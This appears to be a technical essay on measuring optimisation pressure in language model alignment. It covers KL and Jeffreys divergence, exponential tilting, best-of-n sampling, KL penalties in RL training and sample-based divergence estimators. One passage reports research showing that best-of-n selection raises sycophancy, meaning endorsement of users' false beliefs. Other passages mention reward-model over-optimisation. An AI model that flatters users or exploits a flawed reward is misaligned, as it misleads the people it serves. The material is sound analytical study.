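- A language model writes one token at a time. To follow the tilt, it must adjust each token's probability for the rewards of every possible continuation. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) solves a simple version, in which each token depends only on the previous one, by working backwards from the end of the answer. Nobody can list all the continuations for a real model.
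- Standard GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, so its β is no longer a price in the original reward units.
- Implementations of the penalty may not follow the gradient of the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one widely used way of adding the penalty to the training loss gives a biased gradient. In its tests on a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, the unbiased versions always did better.

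Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the combined shortfall. They first rewrote the gain as the covariance between the reward and w under the base model, which is the selection term of the Price equation with reward as the trait. Samples from the base model are therefore enough to estimate what an exact tilt would achieve. Aouad and colleagues similarly approximate the tilt without training, by reweighting a pool of base-model answers.

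Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 answers per prompt to estimate the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering dangerous requests safely. They then trained models with GRPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the older standard algorithm). Even the best runs from an extensive search over settings stayed well below the estimated limit at every divergence tested, while best-of-n came close to it. An estimate from 10,000 answers cannot show a divergence above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so the comparison provides little evidence about heavier optimisation. Within that range, β · J is a better guide to the reward gain a trained model could have achieved than to its actual gain.

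### The tilt reaches a given reward at the least KL

Suppose some other policy p has the same average proxy reward as the tilt. Its objective is lower by β · D(p‖p₁), and since the rewards are equal, the whole difference must come from a larger penalty. Therefore

D(p‖p₀) = D(p₁‖p₀) + D(p‖p₁).

No policy can reach that average reward with less KL divergence than the tilt, so no policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher average reward.

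This is why a KL budget leads to the same policies as a KL penalty. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) writes the problem both ways, and the solution is a tilt in each case. With a budget, β takes the value at which the tilted policy uses the whole budget. This β is also the rate at which reward rises with the budget, so adding 0.01 nats raises reward by about β/100 points.

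A KL budget can limit the average divergence over prompts or the divergence on each prompt. Mroueh limits the average, which gives every prompt the same β and lets the policy use more of the budget on the prompts where rewards vary most. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to each prompt separately. The value of β then generally differs between prompts, and the identity with a single β no longer holds for the averages.

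Near-optimal policies must also be close to the tilt. If a policy has the same KL divergence from the base model as the tilt and earns ε less reward, its KL divergence from the tilt is exactly ε/β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses a result of this kind to show that best-of-n and the tilt become similar.

The least-KL property also appears in biology. Solomon Kullback proposed that someone who learns new facts, such as the average of some quantity, should adopt the distribution that fits them while diverging as little as possible from the old one. Statisticians normally postulate this rule, but Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, derives it for populations that follow the replicator equation, provided that each type's growth rate is a weighted sum of fixed traits, with weights that may change over time. At every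 moment, such a population has the smallest KL divergence from its starting distribution that is compatible with its current trait averages.

If the proxy reward is the only trait and its weight is constant, the population in Karev's model is the exponential tilt, and 1/β grows in proportion to time. With several traits, the result covers a reward that is the sum of separate scores, such as accuracy and brevity. Of all distributions with the same average accuracy and brevity scores, the tilt has the smallest KL.

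The principle of minimal production of information concerns only the shape of the distribution at a given average. It doesn't restrain selection, because selection produces the averages that serve as constraints, and they can move as far as the fitnesses take them. In Karev's formula for the speed, the divergence from the starting distribution grows at a rate equal to the covariance between each type's current growth rate and its accumulated growth. With constant growth rates, this rate is the elapsed time multiplied by the variance of the growth rates, so the divergence at first accelerates. If the environment changes so that the types it used to favour are at a disadvantage, the covariance becomes negative and the population moves back towards its starting distribution.

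### The price of a standard deviation

Suppose the proxy rewards of the base model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(r/β) moves its centre up by σ²/β, or k = σ/β standard deviations, and leaves its width unchanged. By the previous section's result for a shifted normal distribution, J is k² nats and the KL divergence is k²/2 nats. The full policies have the same divergences as the score distributions, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same score r by the same factor, which is proportional to exp(r/β).

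| Rise in mean proxy reward | β | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | J (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | σ | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2σ | σ/2 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 3σ | σ/3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10σ | σ/10 | 50 | 72 | 100 |

Each row satisfies the identity. In the third row, for example, β · J = σ/3 × 9 = 3σ. The KL divergence rises with the square of the gain, so the third standard deviation of gain adds 2.5 nats, five times as much as the first.

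The base model would produce an answer ten standard deviations above its average, as in the last row, about once in 10²³ attempts. Actual reward distributions will not be normal that far out, so the row mainly illustrates the arithmetic.

### A ceiling for light-tailed rewards

When the proxy reward is normally distributed, the proxy gain is exactly √(2σ² · KL). For a much wider class of rewards, the same expression is an upper limit on the gain of any policy, whatever algorithm produced it.

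The condition is that the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that very high and very low scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, with μ for the base model's average reward,

log E₀[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every number t.

The ceiling follows from the optimum of the penalised objective. No policy can exceed β log Z, whichever β one chooses, and with the sub-Gaussian condition this means that

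gain ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β).

The right-hand side is smallest when β = σ/√(2·KL), where it equals √(2σ² · KL).

Mroueh proves the ceiling for any policy with a finite KL divergence from the base model and applies it to both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Here σ is the smallest number that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, and it can be larger than the standard deviation if the rewards are skewed. Any bounded reward satisfies this condition, with σ at most half the distance between its lowest and highest values. For a score between 0 and 1, the gain therefore can't exceed √(KL/2). In the two-answer example the ceiling is 0.256, just above the actual gain of 0.25. But Mroueh notes that reward models usually end in a layer with unbounded output, so we can only assume that they satisfy the condition.

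The limit is weaker if high scores are more common than the condition allows. For sub-gamma rewards, a class with somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term c · KL to the limit, where c depends on the tail. At large budgets, the reward gain can then grow almost in proportion to the budget. For still heavier tails, Zhang and colleagues note that the average reward can be arbitrarily high within any positive KL budget.

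If the new policy's rewards are also sub-Gaussian, the KL divergence in the opposite direction gives a second upper bound, and the lower of the two applies. Mroueh derives both bounds as limiting cases of a more general one.

In the normal case, the identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives the same number as the ceiling, since β · J = σ²/β = √(2σ² · KL). The identity looks linear in the divergence, but β shrinks as the budget grows. They therefore go too far when they say the identity disproves that reward grows with the square root of KL, and when they call the ceiling unachievable. They are right that the ceiling is generally not exact and that their covariance formula can replace it when samples from the base model are available.

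Mroueh's inequality limits how far the average reward can fall as well as how far it can rise. It also applies to the true reward if the true reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model. A budget of 0.5 nats therefore guarantees that the average true reward falls by no more than one σ, with σ now measured for the true reward. At 10 nats the limit is 4.5σ, which is rarely tight enough to be reassuring.

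### Why the cost of small steps does not add up

The KL divergences of the many small updates in training can add up to far less than the KL divergence between the final policy and the base model. The sum fell short in the three-generation example of the previous section, and the normal case shows how large the shortfall can become. Suppose each of 100 updates raises the mean proxy reward by 0.1 standard deviations. Each update has a KL divergence of 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, so the sum is 0.5 nats. But the final policy's mean is ten standard deviations above the base model's, so its KL divergence from the base model is 50 nats, a hundred times the sum. Likewise, J is 0.01 nats per update, which adds up to 1 nat, but J between the base model and the final policy is 100 nats.

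The log density ratios of the updates add up, but their KL divergences don't, because each averages over a different policy. An update's KL divergence averages its log ratio over the policy that the update produces, whereas the divergence from the base model averages every update's log ratio over the final policy. The first update made nearly all of the final policy's answers more likely, so it contributes 0.995 nats when averaged over those answers, instead of 0.005. The last update contributes 0.005 nats either way.

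The sum can also overstate the divergence from the base model. If the last 50 updates undo the first 50, the policy ends where it began, but the sum is still 0.5 nats. The sum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the divergence, which has to be measured directly.

Some training safeguards limit each update but not the total divergence from the base model. PPO, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, typically limits each update by clipping the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the previous policy's. A penalty on divergence from the most recent policy has the same limitation. Because n exact tilts at penalty β are equivalent to a single tilt at penalty β/n, the effective penalty on divergence from the base model keeps falling during training.

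Such a penalty can still help stabilise training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with a version of GRPO that penalises divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed in a task with rare rewards, and its error rose during training. A training report that mentions "a KL penalty" may therefore mean one that limits the total divergence or one that only restrains the change at each step.

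### Which training methods keep the penalty

Whether published methods penalise divergence from the base model depends largely on where the reward comes from. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the usual purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the answers for which a learned reward model is reliable. If a program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and the penalty may only hinder training.

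Much of the work on reasoning models has followed this logic. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, Xiaomi's MiMo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1 among the projects that trained without the penalty. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty significantly restricted the growth of answer length, which matters when models learn to reason at greater length. When the Skywork-OR1 team tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence quickly dropped towards zero and scores on a set of competition problems stopped improving. Light-R1 and Logic-RL reported substantial gains with the penalty, so it does not always prevent learning.

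*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a more specific reason for setting β to zero. Its model has to learn when to answer quickly and when to stop reasoning early. The base model rarely does either, and a KL penalty is largest for behaviour that is rare in the base model.

The effect of a KL penalty on rare behaviour depends on its coefficient, β. Suppose a checker gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and the base model is right once in a thousand attempts. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of being right by exp(1/β), so it is right 96% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 13% at β = 0.2. A moderate penalty therefore need not rule out rare behaviour at the optimum. It can still slow the search for that behaviour, because the model rarely samples a correct answer while the penalty applies to every answer.

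Projects with less trustworthy rewards tend to keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, sets its strength to 0.1 and gives over-optimisation as the reason. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, uses it against degraded language, format drift and "exploitative outputs". It divides the divergence by the length of the answer, so a long answer can accumulate many more nats than a short one for the same penalty. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which trains a model without outside feedback on its answers, calls the penalty "a critical regularization mechanism" and recommends tuning it carefully, especially for models that have to work outside the domain they trained on.

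Without a penalty, the objective does not determine how far the policy should move from the base model. In the example with the checker, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same reward. The one closest to the base model keeps that model's correct answers in their original proportions and has a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats. Another might give the same correct answer in the same words every time and have a much larger divergence.

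## How many bits best-of-n sampling applies

In best-of-n sampling, the number of draws, n, largely determines the divergence from the base model, whereas a training run without a KL penalty can end at almost any divergence. A short calculation gives the probability of every answer under best-of-n. It depends only on how the answers rank by reward, so the result is the same for any scale or distribution of rewards.

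### The density ratio

Let u be an answer's proxy-reward quantile, meaning the share of the base model's answers that score lower. A median answer has u = 0.5. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns a given answer when one draw produces it and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces it, and each of the others scores lower with probability u, so the density ratio is

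w = n · u^(n−1).

With n = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as probable and a median answer becomes 2,048 times less probable. Only answers in the top 17% become more probable. In biology, the same formula describes n − 1 generations of selection in which each type's fitness is its original u.

Since w never exceeds n, best-of-n cannot give much probability to an extremely rare answer unless n is very large. Zhang and colleagues use a related bound to show that the average reward under best-of-n stays bounded even when rewards are heavy-tailed, a case where a KL budget does not guarantee this.

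By the Price equation, selection changes the average of any trait by the trait's covariance with w. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the best-of-n version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to endorse a user's false beliefs. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers are sycophantic, and these are spread evenly over the top fifth of the reward model's ranking. Half the answers in the top fifth are then sycophantic. Best-of-16 picks an answer from the top fifth 97% of the time, so the rate of sycophancy rises from 10% to 49%.

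### Both directions of KL, and J

The log density ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, so the divergences depend only on the average of log u. Before selection, u is uniform between 0 and 1 and log u averages −1. After selection, u has density n · u^(n−1) and log u averages −1/n. Therefore, in nats,

D(p₁‖p₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

D(p₀‖p₁) = n − 1 − log n,

J = (n − 1)²/n.

Frank's identity gives the same J. Log fitness is (n − 1) log u, and selection raises its average from −(n − 1) to −(n − 1)/n.

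In bits, the values are as follows.

| n | D(p₁‖p₀) | D(p₀‖p₁) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 1,431 | 1,440 |
| 60,000 | 14.4 | 86,544 | 86,559 |

For large n, the KL divergence grows by about one bit each time n doubles. It is lower than log n by almost one nat (1.44 bits). OpenAI notes that log n is the naive guess, because best-of-n roughly selects the top 1/n of answers. The exact value is lower because the selection is less sharp than that. About 37% of the time, none of the n draws falls in the top 1/n.

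Because KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, heavy optimisation requires a very large number of draws. A KL divergence of 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per answer, and 20 nats would take 1.3 billion. OpenAI therefore considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation and typically uses reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

### Why J is so large

At n = 1,000, J is 169 times the KL divergence, and nearly all of it comes from D(p₀‖p₁), the average of −log w over the base model's answers. Best-of-1,000 makes a median answer about 2⁹⁸⁹ times less probable, so that answer counts as 989 bits in the average. Answers from the bottom half of the ranking account for 84% of J. By contrast, no answer becomes more than 1,000 times more probable, which is about 10 bits.

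Most of the growth in J as n increases reflects changes with no practical effect. Best-of-1,000 returns a below-median answer about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Raising n to 2,000 squares that probability, but nobody would see such an answer in either case. The change doubles J and raises the KL divergence by one bit.

J also depends more heavily on rare events than a measure of optimisation pressure should. Suppose the reward model fails once in a million requests, and the system then returns an answer without any selection. Every answer now keeps at least a millionth of its original probability, so D(p₀‖p₁) cannot exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. J falls from 1,440 bits to less than 29, although users would rarely notice the fault and the KL divergence barely changes.

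### Ties and prompts with few answers

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Many papers have treated it as the exact value.

The formula assumes that each answer occupies a single point in the ranking. But an answer that the base model gives 10% of the time occupies a tenth of the range of u, and its density ratio w is the average of n · u^(n−1) over that tenth. If the procedure breaks ties at random, answers with equal rewards share a stretch of the range, and their density ratios are averaged in the same way. Averaging evens out the differences in w, which can only lower the KL divergence in either direction and J, so all three formulas are upper bounds.

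The formula can give values far above the actual divergences when a checker marks answers only as right or wrong. If the base model is right half the time, best-of-16 is wrong only when all 16 draws are wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. The KL divergence is then about 1 bit, while the formula gives 2.65. More draws cannot raise it above 1 bit, because a policy that is always right has only doubled the probability of each right answer. The Jeffreys divergence J is 8.0 bits, while the formula gives 20.3, and it grows by half a bit with every extra draw.

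The KL divergence is even smaller for harder and easier questions. If the base model is right once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 applies only 0.04 bits, because all 16 draws are usually wrong and the choice among them is random. If it is right 99% of the time, best-of-16 applies 0.01 bits, because almost every draw is already right. A developer who reports 2.65 bits for a set of such questions would overstate the KL divergence on every one of them.

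Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. If δ is one in a million and n is 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats. δ is often this small for long free-form answers, because the model rarely writes exactly the same text twice. The formula fails when n is so large that the best answer appears many times among the samples. If the base model gives its highest-scoring answer with probability ε, the KL divergence approaches log(1/ε) as n grows, but the formula's value keeps increasing without limit.

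In one of their constructed examples, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence levels off at about 2 bits once the second-best answer is reliably drawn, and rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best answer starts to appear. They also tested four hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overestimated the KL divergence even at n of about 20.

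To correct for this, Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the divergence from the base-model probability ε of the answer that the procedure actually selects. A simple version averages

log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

over selected answers. This average is never below the true KL divergence, but it is almost a nat too high when every answer is rare and n is large. Their refined estimator removes most of that excess. They conjecture that it too is an upper bound on average, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support the conjecture.

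The correction favours best-of-n in published comparisons. Where plots of proxy reward against KL use the formula, best-of-n reaches a given reward with at most the divergence shown, and sometimes less.

### Keeping only the top fraction

Another way to select is to keep drawing until an answer reaches a set threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction f of the base model's answers reach the threshold, each of them becomes 1/f times as probable and the rest have probability zero. The KL divergence is log(1/f) and J is infinite, as with the one-in-eight filter earlier.

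Beirami and colleagues found a way to estimate this KL divergence when f is unknown. If the first acceptable answer arrives on draw M, the estimate is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero when M is 1. Its expected value is exactly log(1/f). This is because the term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − f)^k, and the series Σ (1 − f)^k/k equals log(1/f).

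To compare the methods, suppose a developer wants the selected answer to beat a fresh answer from the base model 90% of the time, as judged by the proxy. This win rate is the average of u after selection, which is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − f/2 for the threshold. The developer therefore needs best-of-9 or a threshold that admits the top fifth of answers. An exponential tilt with u as the reward and β = 0.1 achieves this win rate with the least KL divergence.

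| Method | KL (bits) | J (bits) | Draws per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt on u | 1.88 | 5.8 | – |
| Best-of-9 | 1.89 | 10.3 | 9 |
| Top fifth | 2.32 | infinite | 5 on average |

Best-of-9 is within 0.01 bits of the lowest possible KL divergence. The threshold needs fewer draws but more divergence, because it treats all answers in the top fifth alike. Beirami and colleagues likewise conclude that best-of-n gives more reward for a given divergence, while the threshold gives more reward for a given amount of computing. They also mention a blockwise variant of best-of-n that selects after each block of tokens and generally reaches similar trade-offs with n about ten times smaller.

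### Yudkowsky's measure and its successors

A share 1 − u of the base model's answers are at least as good as an answer at quantile u. With base-model probabilities as the reference, that answer therefore scores −log₂(1 − u) bits on the scale in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. An answer in the top 1% scores at least 6.6 bits.

For best-of-n, the average score has a simple form. The score of a random draw, in nats, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the largest of n such scores averages

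Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

This is 2.2 bits for n = 2, 4.9 bits for n = 16, 10.8 bits for n = 1,000 and 16.7 bits for n = 60,000. These figures are 1.9 to 2.3 bits higher than the KL divergences, partly because a single random draw, with no optimisation, averages 1.44 bits on Yudkowsky's scale.

Yudkowsky's measure distinguishes good selection from bad, which the divergences can't do. If a programming error makes the procedure keep the lowest-scoring of 1,000 draws, the KL divergence is still 8.52 bits and the Jeffreys divergence is still 1,440 bits, but the average score on Yudkowsky's measure drops to 0.0014 bits.

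One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure repeats a fallacy associated with p-values. It uses the probability of doing at least this well by chance, but someone deciding whether an outcome came from an optimiser needs to compare the probability of that particular outcome with and without one. The density ratio w makes that comparison. An answer exactly at the 99th percentile scores 6.6 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, but w for best-of-1,000 is 0.044 there. The base model is 23 times as likely as best-of-1,000 to produce an answer of that rank, because best-of-1,000 usually does much better. The objection seems right about inferring that an optimiser was at work, but it matters less if the aim is only to describe how good the outcome was.

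MacDermott's 2023 review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looks for a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Utilities capture this difference, which rankings leave out. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure must stay the same after adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number.

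One candidate in the review measures each utility from the worst possible outcome. It then calculates what fraction of the default expected utility, measured this way, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result no longer depends on the zero or unit of the utility scale, but it depends too heavily on the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability can bring every score close to zero, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding the catastrophe.

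The review also covers John Wentworth's proposal to turn utilities into a probability distribution proportional to 2 raised to the utility. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the number of bits that a code built for that distribution needs to describe the outcome. But the bits saved equal the utility gained, so doubling every utility doubles the supposed amount of optimisation. The review does not find a satisfactory measure.

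The gain in average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the base model's reward, meets both of the review's invariance conditions, and an imaginary outcome with zero probability doesn't affect it. But it isn't measured in bits, and a terrible outcome with a small but positive probability can still inflate the standard deviation.

### The dispute over the reference distribution

All these measures require a reference distribution, which describes what would have happened without the optimiser. Commenters on the review disagreed about whether this distribution can be objective. One objected that learning more about how a system works would make its outputs count as less optimised, since they would no longer be surprising. Defenders replied that surprise should be measured by how unlikely the outcome would be without the optimiser. If a room had a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without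 a cleaning robot, and the robot tidies it, the result counts as 11 bits however well the observer understands the robot.

Another commenter objected that this reply still left a useful reference distribution to be found, which they called "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and difficult in a desert, so the distribution would have to reflect how hard each outcome is to achieve in each place.

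Much of the difficulty disappears for language models, because developers can run the base model and record its outputs. Developers still have to choose which model, prompt and sampling settings count as the base, and this choice affects the number of bits. A policy that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model, is one bit away from a base model that is right half the time and about 10 bits away from one that is right once in a thousand attempts.

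The best-of-n formulas do not reflect this choice, because they give 2.65 bits for n = 16 with any base model whose answers rarely repeat or tie. That figure measures only the selection among the 16 draws. If the developer has already trained the model that produces them, the final policy could diverge much more from the original model, and adding 2.65 bits to the divergence from training would not generally give the correct total.

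### Best-of-n as an exponential tilt

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is an exponential tilt with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). This follows because the density ratio is proportional to u^(n−1), which equals exp((n − 1) log u). Drawing more samples therefore acts like weakening the KL penalty. The identity from the previous section also holds, since the average of log u rises by (n − 1)/n, which equals β · J.

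The logarithm means that best-of-n mostly avoids bad answers. The gap between answers at the 1st and 2nd percentiles is log 2, the same as the gap between the median answer and the very best. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the method's use of only the ranking of rewards and not their size, makes it more robust to flaws in the reward model. A very high score counts for no more than a narrow first place. But if a flawed answer ranks first and the base model gives it 2% of the time, best-of-100 will still return it 87% of the time.

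A tilt on the raw reward generally produces a different policy from best-of-n sampling. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when rewards don't tie, the two policies coincide only if the rewards have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. They can still be close for long answers. If n grows exponentially with the number of tokens, the KL divergence between them per token tends to zero. The proof lets each token depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, whereas an earlier proof required the tokens to be independent. It still assumes that the reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring parts of the answer.

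### Comparing the methods at equal proxy gain

If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the average gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n draws. No exact general formula exists, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several approximations and tabulates values for small n. The gain is 1.77 standard deviations for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. A tilt that gains k standard deviations has a KL divergence of k²/2 nats and a Jeffreys divergence of k² nats, so best-of-n can be compared with a tilt that has the same gain. All divergences below are in nats.

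| n | Gain (standard deviations) | KL, best-of-n | KL, tilt | J, best-of-n | J, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 998 | 10.5 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 59,998 | 18.2 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to the tilt's minimum, exceeding it by 21% at n = 2 and 10% at n = 60,000. The Jeffreys divergences differ more, by a factor of 1.6 at n = 2, 95 at n = 1,000 and about 3,300 at n = 60,000.

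The two policies differ in how often they give poor answers. The tilt moves the whole bell curve upwards without narrowing it, so after a gain of 3.24 standard deviations the tilted policy still gives an answer below the base model's median about once in 1,700 attempts. Best-of-1,000 practically never does. This difference matters to a developer who worries about occasional bad answers, but J exaggerates it. With the one-in-a-million fault described earlier, the J of best-of-1,000 would be below 20 nats instead of 998.

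KL is therefore the better scale for comparing the two methods in their ideal forms, at least when rewards are roughly normal. Within best-of-n, J rises with n, but so does KL, and n is already known. None of these figures involves the true reward, which Gao and colleagues examined separately for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses each time a user asks a question. BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), by Sessa and colleagues, moves that extra computation into training. It trains a model so that a single draw from it resembles the best of n draws from the base model. The training objective is the model's Jeffreys divergence from the best-of-n policy, rather than from the base model. A model that imitated best-of-1,000 perfectly would have an objective of zero, although its Jeffreys divergence from the base model would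 be 998 nats.

The training uses KL divergence in both directions. Minimising the KL divergence from the best-of-n policy to the model is ordinary supervised learning on the winning answers. This pushes the model to cover everything best-of-n might return, but it can spread the model's probability too widely. Minimising the KL divergence in the other direction gives a reinforcement-learning update that rewards answers for their estimated quantile. On its own, this update can make the model collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

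Sessa and colleagues tested the combination by training a model to summarise news articles, with n = 8. Weighting the two directions equally kept both divergences from the target low, whereas training on one direction alone left the other divergence higher. The combined objective also raised the reward quantiles about as much as the reinforcement-learning direction alone, and more than supervised learning alone.

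Best-of-n is awkward to imitate directly when n is large, because drawing examples takes a lot of compute and small errors in the estimated quantiles have large effects. Sessa and colleagues instead imitate best-of-2 repeatedly, each time relative to a recent version of the model. Ten exact rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, just as a ten-round knockout tournament picks the best of 1,024 entrants. Each round would have a KL divergence of 0.28 bits and a J of 0.72 bits from the previous one, adding up to 2.8 and 7.2 bits over the ten rounds. Measured directly from the original model, the final divergences would be 8.6 and 1,474 bits.

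The practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer from the current model and two from a slowly moving average of its past versions. The current model's answer incurs a penalty only if it scores below both others, which roughly reproduces best-of-n's emphasis on avoiding bad answers. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at four penalty strengths. Google used it to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report the distance from the base model in KL, not J.

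## Estimating the divergence of a trained language model

There is no formula for a trained model's KL divergence like the one for best-of-n, and summing p₁ log(p₁/p₀) over every possible answer is infeasible, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. The estimate includes both changes that raised the proxy reward and changes unrelated to it.

### The plain estimate

To estimate D(p₁‖p₀), a researcher draws an answer from the trained model and computes the probability each model assigns to every token, given the tokens before it. The log ratios of these probabilities add up to log w for the whole answer. The estimate is the average of log w over many answers and prompts.

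Suppose the trained model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the base model gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The log ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41 nats. They add up to 1.10, so training has made this answer three times as probable.

The estimate is unbiased, or right on average. However, log w is negative for any answer that training has made less probable, so a small sample can give a negative estimate of the divergence, which is never negative. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, call the estimate "very rough and ill-behaved".

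Sampling estimates the divergence well enough to describe a finished model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. The KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one answer per prompt, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, or about 2%. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 nats for one answer to one prompt. This noise matters more during training, when the algorithm estimates the penalty from a small batch at every step.

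### Lower-variance estimates

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas for a sample drawn from the trained model:

k1 = log w,

k2 = (log w)²/2,

k3 = log w + 1/w − 1.

k1 is the plain estimate, log w. k2 is never negative but has a bias, which is small when the two distributions are close. k3 adds the correction 1/w − 1 to log w. The correction averages zero, because the average of 1/w over samples from the trained model is Σ p₁ · p₀/p₁ = 1. When log w is low, 1/w is high, so their errors partly cancel. Like k2, k3 is never negative.

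Schulman tested the formulas on two normal distributions with the same width and different means. The table shows his results for the first two divergences and the same calculation for a third. Each standard deviation is for a single sample and is given as a multiple of the true KL divergence.

| True KL (nats) | k1, standard deviation | k2, bias | k2, standard deviation | k3, standard deviation |
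|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 250% | 3.5 | 30 |

At 0.005 nats, k3 needs about 200 samples for a standard error of 10%, while k1 needs 40,000. In this normal example, k3 loses its advantage at 0.63 nats and is far worse than k1 at 5 nats. This happens because 1/w is enormous for answers that the base model gives often and the trained model gives very rarely.

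Amini and colleagues found that k3 underestimated the divergence in a GPT-2 experiment where the rare answers were negative reviews. It gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, while the plain estimator gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. They attribute the bias to numerical instability, but a shortage of rare samples would have the same effect, because 1/w averages one only if the sample includes enough of them. Without them, k3 is up to one nat too low, and the observed shortfall of 0.48 nats is within that range.

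Multiplying the correction by a smaller coefficient has limited benefit. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between log w and 1/w over trained-model samples is −J, so the best coefficient is J divided by the variance of 1/w. In the normal example, that coefficient removes 99.5% of the variance of k1 at 0.005 nats, but only 58% at 0.5 nats and 0.05% at 5 nats. With GPT-2, the best coefficient gave no visible improvement over the plain estimate.

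k3 remains popular because most software applies it to single tokens, where the divergence is usually small. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* shows the danger of applying it to whole answers. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three formulas on language models that do not write from left to right, and reports severe instability for k3 and steady training for k2.

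At every position, a language model computes probabilities for all possible next tokens, but the plain estimate does not use all this information. As a remedy, Amini and colleagues propose calculating the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and adding up these values along the sampled answer. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao-Blackwellisation.

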